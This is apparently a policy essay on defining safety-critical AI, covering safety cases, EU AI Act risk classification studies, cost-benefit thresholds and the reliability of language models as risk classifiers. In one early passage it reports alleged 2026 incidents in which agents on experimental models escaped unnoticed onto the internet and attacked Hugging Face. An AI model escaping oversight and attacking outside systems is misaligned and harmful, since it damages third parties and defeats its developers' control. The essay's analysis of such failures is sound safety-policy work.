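Aviation regulators have long assessed software in the context of its use. The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but it approves software only for its role in a particular aircraft, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. They compare the general quality of software to the quality of the metal in a component. Good metal is necessary, but it is not enough to certify an aircraft.

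So frontier models can do serious harm as parts of some systems, but that alone doesn't put their developers in a safety-critical industry, just as supplying steel for a bridge doesn't put a steelworks in one. Knight would be more inclined to include the developer, since he counts a compiler as safety-critical when it helps to build a safety-critical product. Unlike a steelworks, a developer can also use a single update to change a model that thousands of customers already rely on. Bloomfield and Rushby want failures in delivering such updates assessed too, citing the CrowdStrike crash.

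A better reason to include the developer is that development itself can cause harm, even if the system has no customers. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, according to the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the state filed against OpenAI in November. California alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, tested them without the safeguards it puts on public versions, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. In October, OpenAI said it was reviewing its "misaligned models" and had found nothing else close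 to the July incident, Fortune reports.

This case is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because the attack depended on a route to the internet and weak monitoring as well as on the models' skill. But OpenAI was running the whole system, so it can't pass responsibility to whoever chose the use. The complaint describes a cyberattack rather than injuries, so the incident is good evidence that AI development can harm outsiders but weaker evidence that it can kill them. The same agents could have done more harm in a hospital's network.

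Developers who want to borrow methods from safety-critical industries need to know which ones transfer. Bloomfield and Rushby divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps and consider how each applies to foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many uses.

| Step | With a foundation model |
|---|---|
| Describe the environment; state what the system must do; find the hazards; set safety requirements; check that these cover the hazards | The developer rarely knows the environment, so the company building the application has to do this |
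| Specify how the system works; verify that it meets the safety requirements | Hard for everyone, because nobody understands in detail how a learned model works |
| Set out the whole argument, with evidence, in an assurance case | Depends on all the steps above |

Bloomfield and Rushby regard finding the hazards, checking the requirements and making the final argument as the most important and failure-prone steps. They attribute accidents of modern aircraft to wrong requirements, as with MCAS, and say none came from a failure to verify that the system met its requirements. Yet they found that the AI safety frameworks they examined relied on weak methods such as red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and on adjusting the model when the testers succeed. They compare this to a fox guarding the henhouse and would rather add a separate guard that engineers can verify.

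Their objection that the developer doesn't know the environment doesn't apply to the developer's own laboratory. OpenAI couldn't list every clinic and factory that might use a model, but it could list the networks its test agents might reach. An engineer could write down the hazard in one line: an agent able to break into computers has a path to the internet and nobody is watching it. The first five steps are therefore feasible for training and testing, though not for the model's future uses.

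Using the name of a safety method without following the method could make things worse. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI companies and some safety organisations have replaced established safety methods and terms with vague alternatives. They worry most that the military might deploy a foundation model based on tests that no weapons or reactor engineer would accept. AI developers have largely proposed their own limits on risk, whereas nuclear and defence systems have to meet accepted ones.

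Feakins and colleagues find evidence of such a gap, although they favour borrowing from older industries. They report that most safety cases for frontier AI argue, at the time of release, that tests found no dangerous behaviour. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds at it are only part of the case for its safety. A safety case for an AI model would similarly have to cover its training and what happens after release. They also point out that developers justify using safety cases by the method's success in older industries, which is not a valid justification if developers leave out the parts that made the method work.

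The Code of Practice could have the same problem. The measures in the Commission's report require a developer to decide who oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks each risk, give those people enough money, staff and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk. Boeing had people in most of these roles when it underrated the risk from MCAS. The roles are worth having, but a developer could fill them all without anyone setting a limit on how often a model may cause harm.

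Khlaaf and Myers West are right to worry about the vocabulary, but their argument supports applying the old standards properly, not exempting developers. The case for treating frontier development as safety-critical is strongest for training and testing models that can do serious damage by their own actions, because the developer controls the system at that stage and can analyse its hazards. This reasoning does not justify calling every product built on such a model safety-critical, or calling any of them safe because the developer has a safety case. A company that puts the model into an infusion pump still has to make its own safety case for the pump.

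## How wide to draw the category

If a definition is too narrow, companies can sell a dangerous application without the tests that would have exposed the danger. A definition that is too wide makes companies spend money proving that harmless software is safe. It can also lead to deaths by delaying AI that would have prevented accidents, such as a forklift brake that has to wait a year for an assessor.

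The harm from drawing the category too narrowly is much easier to see than the harm from drawing it too widely. An accident with an unchecked product has identifiable victims and often leads to an inquiry, but nobody can name the worker whom a new brake would have saved if checks had not delayed it. Officials who expect blame for accidents therefore have a reason to draw the category too widely.

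### A threshold for inclusion

A simple rule weighs the two errors against each other. Let *p* be the chance that an application causes serious harm while it is in use, *L* the loss if it does, *a* the share of that harm the safety regime would avert, and *C* the regime's cost. The application belongs in the category when

*p* × *L* × *a* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*L* × *a*).

Suppose, with invented figures, that the regime costs 200,000 euros and averts half the harm, and that the loss would be 10 million euros. The threshold is

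200,000 / (10,000,000 × 0.5) = 4 percent.

If the loss would be 100 million euros, the threshold falls to 0.4 percent.

The invented cost is close to a real estimate. Studies for the European Commission in 2021 estimated that complying with the AI Act would cost a company with 50 employees 216,000 to 319,000 euros for one product in its first year. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 study of German AI startups from appliedAI Institute for Europe, includes this figure. The median startup in that study had raised between 1.4 and 2.4 million euros, depending on its risk class, so compliance for one product could take roughly 9 to 22 percent of that money.

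The cost should also include delay. If the product would prevent harm worth 1 million euros a year and the regime holds it up for a year, the total cost rises from 200,000 to 1.2 million euros. The threshold for a loss of 10 million euros rises from 4 to 24 percent.

The rule also shows the value of having more than one regime. Suppose a light regime costs 20,000 euros and averts a fifth of the harm. For a loss of 10 million, it is worth having above

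20,000 / (10,000,000 × 0.2) = 1 percent.

The full regime costs 180,000 euros more and averts a further 30 percent of the harm, so the extra expense is worthwhile only above

180,000 / (10,000,000 × 0.3) = 6 percent.

An application with a 3 percent chance of serious harm gets the light regime when both regimes are available. If the full regime were the only option, neither would apply, because 3 percent is below the 4 percent threshold for using it in that case. Integrity levels allow a choice between lighter and fuller requirements, but a law that sorts AI only into high-risk and everything else does not.

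### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats *p* and *L* as known. If one engineer puts the chance of harm at 1 percent and another at 10 percent, they will reach opposite conclusions about a 4 percent threshold. Even specialists can disagree widely. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI replies about mental health on factors that included likelihood and severity. Only about 27 percent of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the replies. The experts disagreed most about the replies with the highest stakes. Their disagreement was systematic because they worked from different clinical frameworks, so adding raters would not necessarily have resolved it.

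One sensible response is to buy information first. A hazard analysis for 10,000 euros may show whether the 200,000 is worth spending.

The rule also leaves out who bears the harm. It counts a loss of one euro each to 10 million customers the same as a loss of 10 million euros split among a few families. The company usually pays for the regime, while most of the benefit goes to the people who could be hurt, such as workers near a forklift.

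Finally, the rule requires a monetary value for everything. Economists put one on preventing a death, although many people dislike the practice, but there is no comparable figure for being refused a job because of one's sex. Leaving such a harm out of the calculation in effect values it at zero, so for harm to rights the rule can inform a decision but shouldn't be the only basis for it.

### How consistently people classify

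A threshold is useful only if different people put the same application on the same side of it. The early evidence was discouraging. In *AI Act* (2023), appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI in industry, classified 106 business systems under drafts of the law. It found 19 high-risk systems, 44 low-risk ones and one that might be prohibited. It couldn't classify the other 42, or 40 percent, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18 to 58 percent.

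Some of the doubts concerned the phrase "safety component". For example, appliedAI couldn't tell whether AI with a safety-critical task still counted as one if a backup would take over when it failed. The amended Act leaves much the same question open for AI that optimises a boiler. Other doubts are out of date because appliedAI's study predates the exemption for minor tasks.

Also in 2023, Hanif, Constantino and colleagues, in *Tough Decisions?*, gave eight cases to 16 people, seven of them with legal training. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.32 for four obvious cases, such as a spam filter, and 0.23 for four difficult ones, such as automatic speech transcription. A decision tree raised agreement on the obvious cases to 0.44 but lowered it on the difficult ones to 0.09. These figures are rough because there were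 so few people and cases. Still, a decision tree can only help if people answer its questions the same way, and the difficult cases were difficult because people answered them differently.

The final text of the law has not removed the problem. In *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026), 78 employees of one large industrial company used an online tool to classify AI systems from their own work. Researchers watched 11 of them. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of those 21 named the question about whether other EU laws required a third-party assessment. Answering that question properly can take detailed knowledge of about 20 product laws.

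The observed group also struggled with "safety component", partly because the Machinery Regulation defines the term differently. An engineer who knows machinery law may therefore misclassify a system without noticing. The study didn't compare the answers with a correct classification, so it shows where people had trouble but not how often they were wrong.

People who classify AI systems also disagree because they lack facts. The appliedAI Institute for Europe tried to classify 628 startups from public descriptions and could not do so for 69 of them. One sold battery-analysis software, which could be high-risk if it performs a safety function in a power grid or a regulated product. Software that plans shifts might be low-risk if it uses only expected customer numbers but high-risk if it uses employees' characteristics. Better definitions won't help with such cases, because somebody has to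 ask the company what the software does.

### Language models as classifiers

A regulator with thousands of systems to sort might want to use AI for the first pass, as the appliedAI Institute for Europe did in its startup study. Five language models voted on each use, and two human reviewers then checked the result. The vote matched the final label for 501 of 559 startups, or 89.6 percent. The models classified 49 low-risk startups and six with only transparency duties as high-risk, but missed none of the 142 that the reviewers considered high-risk.

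The perfect score on high-risk startups is probably inflated, because the reviewers saw the models' labels before deciding, and people tend to accept automated suggestions. Still, the review lowered the high-risk share from 35 percent (197 of 559) to 25 percent.

In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) also found a tendency towards caution. They gave a small model access to the Act and asked it to classify 339 invented scenarios. It recognised 88 percent of the high-risk scenarios but only 29 percent of the minimal-risk ones. Another language model had written the scenarios to fit each class, so the test partly measures whether the two models interpret the law the same way.

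In other tests, the models instead erred toward rating risks too low. For *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025), a model and human experts classified 138 uses of AI and agreed on 90 percent. For the other 14, the experts thought they had too little information to decide, but the model chose "low risk". In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models tended to rate security risks lower than senior specialists did.

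The most worrying results come from car safety. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) tested nine language models on industrial hazard assessments, all about a car that accelerates or drives when it shouldn't. Of its 3,000 cases, 1,000 were for testing. Two engineers who reviewed the existing assessments agreed on about 90 percent of the entries. The models described hazards plausibly but graded them badly. The best scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives rare grades as much weight as common ones.

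When a hazard deserved a safety grade, the models wrongly assigned it to ordinary quality management 14.9 percent of the time. The figure rose to 41 percent when Wu and colleagues asked them to write out their reasoning first. The models were especially weak at judging how well drivers could regain control. They included GPT-5.5, and newer models may well do better, but a written explanation does not guarantee a sound grade.

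A regulator therefore can't assume that a model will err on the safe side. The regulator would have to measure both kinds of error on its own cases, using labels from people who haven't seen the model's answers.

The law can also change faster than the tests. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), a benchmark from November, covers the Act as it stood on 1 May. An assistant could get full marks on the benchmark while using the old definition of a safety component.

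### Forecasts and counts of high-risk AI

In 2021 the European Commission expected 5 to 15 percent of AI applications to be high-risk. The 2023 study put the share at 18 percent or more. In 2026 the appliedAI Institute for Europe counted 142 high-risk startups among the 559 it could classify, or 25.4 percent, and concluded that the share "significantly exceeds" the forecast.

That conclusion is too strong, because the forecast was about applications and the later count was about companies. The institute labelled each startup by its riskiest use, and the startups had about four uses each. If every use independently had a 7 percent chance of being high-risk, the share of startups with at least one high-risk use would be

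1 − 0.93⁴ ≈ 25 percent.

So the count is compatible with a share well inside the forecast. The real share per use is probably above 7 percent, since a company that makes one medical product is likely to make others. The institute also didn't apply the exemption for minor tasks, and applying it would lower the count. The published figures can't show whether the Commission was wrong, but they suggest that a large minority of German AI startups will have to deal with the high-risk rules. That matters more for planning how many assessors and inspectors to hire.

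### When the provider classifies its own system

Under the EU AI Act, the company that supplies a system usually makes the first decision about its class. It pays for the regime but bears only part of the harm. Suppose that of a 10 million euro loss, the provider would itself suffer 1 million in damages and lost sales. Its private threshold is

200,000 / (1,000,000 × 0.5) = 40 percent,

compared with 4 percent for society as a whole. A provider that considered only its own money would leave out everything in between.

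Fines can outweigh the 200,000-euro saving if they are large enough relative to the chance of detection. If the authority checks one provider in 20, a fine has to exceed 200,000 / 0.05 = 4 million euros.

In 2023, appliedAI assumed that companies in doubt would choose the high-risk class to be safe. But vendors told it that customers were very reluctant to use AI that might be high-risk, which gives vendors a commercial reason to conclude that their products are not high-risk. A bank's lawyers might therefore classify a system as high-risk when its supplier has not.

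The European Commission's draft guidelines rate a provider's control over the result as "high" when classification depends on the system's intended purpose and "lower" when it depends on what happens if the system fails. A test based on failure is therefore harder to manipulate, though the provider still holds most of the evidence on how its system fails.

Nobody seems to have compared providers' own classifications with independent ones, and the high-risk duties haven't started yet, so the size of the problem is unknown. A market authority could measure it cheaply by drawing a random sample of systems that providers had classed as not high-risk, having someone else classify them, and publishing the rate of disagreement.

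### Lists, open tests and rulings

Lawmakers can list the uses they want to cover, write a general test, or let a regulator decide each case. The EU combines the first two. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that lawmakers and the Commission assess risk in the abstract when they write or update the list of uses, while providers and the organisations that use AI assess their own systems.

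A list is easy to apply. Most people would agree that Annex III covers software for ranking job applicants, without having to estimate any probability. But a list covers harmless examples along with dangerous ones, and it goes out of date. The list of product laws in Annex I is exhaustive, so a new kind of dangerous product is not covered until lawmakers amend one of those laws or add another.

An open test, such as whether a failure would endanger people, can cover a product that nobody foresaw when the law was written. But it also leads to the disagreement that the classification studies found.

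A regulator that rules on individual cases can ask for missing facts, and its decisions can guide later applicants. But ruling case by case is slow and needs expert staff. South Korea limits the burden by letting companies ask the ministry only when they are unsure. If a German regulator had ruled only on the startups that the appliedAI Institute for Europe couldn't classify, it would have handled about one in nine.

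The EU has no close equivalent. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's highest court can interpret the Act with final authority. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, the guidelines have no formal timetable for adoption. A small company that needs to know whether its battery software is high-risk can't wait years for a court case.

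The best arrangement is probably a list of industries presumed safety-critical, a failure test for whatever the list misses, and quick published rulings for doubtful cases. The list would settle most classifications with little effort, and the rulings would gradually make the failure test more predictable.

### Five applications under each definition

The table applies the main definitions to five applications. We assume that the note-taking software uses a language model to summarise consultations, and that the welfare algorithm is a learned model that officials use to decide who qualifies for home care. For laws and policies with a limited reach, we also assume that the application falls within that reach, for example because a US federal agency uses it.

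| Definition | Forklift brake | Nuclear document search | Grid voltage control | Clinical note-taking | Welfare eligibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure could cause or contribute to serious harm (Knight; Diemert and Weber) | Yes | For safety tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Failure leads directly to a severe accident (MIL-STD-882E) | Yes | No | Probably | No | No |
| Function needs an integrity level (IEC 61508) | Yes | No | If engineers rely on it for protection | No | No |
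| Used in a safety-critical industry | Not in an ordinary warehouse | Yes | On lists that include energy | On lists that include healthcare | No |
| Used in a critical infrastructure sector (US) | Depends on the site | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as part of government |
| High-risk (EU AI Act) | Yes, if on the machinery list | Probably not | Probably, at a critical entity | If it is a medical device that needs outside assessment | Yes |
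| High-impact (US federal policy) | Yes | If a principal basis for a safety decision | Yes | If a principal basis for a care decision | If a principal basis for the decision |
| High-impact (South Korea) | Probably not | If the effect could be significant | Yes | If the effect could be significant | Yes |
| Covered decision (Colorado) | No | No | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Medical device, by intended purpose | No | No | No | Likely in the UK, probably not in the US | No |
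| High-risk use (Anthropic's policy) | Yes | Probably not | Probably | Probably not | Yes |

The forklift brake meets every test based on what a failure can do, because the forklift may crush someone the brake fails to detect. It does badly on the tests based on where it is used, since a furniture warehouse is neither a hazardous industry nor an essential service. It doesn't meet Colorado's test either, because it doesn't decide whether anyone gets a job or a loan.

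Document search has nearly the opposite pattern. A nuclear plant is on every list of dangerous or essential places, but the software has no safety function and a person acts on the results. The cells that depend on the task are the most useful ones here. Suppose a second, independent search costs 2,000 euros and would avert half of a 10 million euro loss. It is worth doing when the chance that an omission leads to such a loss exceeds

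2,000 / (10,000,000 × 0.5) = 0.04 percent.

Only searches that feed into safety work, such as a valve repair, are likely to reach that figure.

Definitions differ on whether a grid controller that keeps the system running also counts as protecting it. IEC 61508 grades a function by how much engineers rely on it for protection, so ordinary control may get no grade even though its failure could black out a region. The EU's explanatory text also leaves doubt about whether ordinary control counts as protection.

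Whether AI note-taking counts as safety-critical depends on how much weight a definition puts on the doctor's check of the note. Under Knight's test the check makes no difference, and note-taking counts because a summary that leaves out a drug could kill a patient. Under MIL-STD-882E the check matters a great deal, because the standard uses the word "directly" and the doctor's check comes between the note and any harm. Under medical device law, the answer depends on the maker's stated purpose, and the British and American authorities interpret the same function differently.

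The welfare algorithm meets the first test only because the benefit is home care, and losing that can be physically dangerous. If the benefit were a small cash payment, the algorithm would probably fail that test, but the EU, South Korea and Colorado would still cover it because they protect access to public services. US federal coverage depends on whether officials base the decision on the algorithm's output or on the applicant's file.
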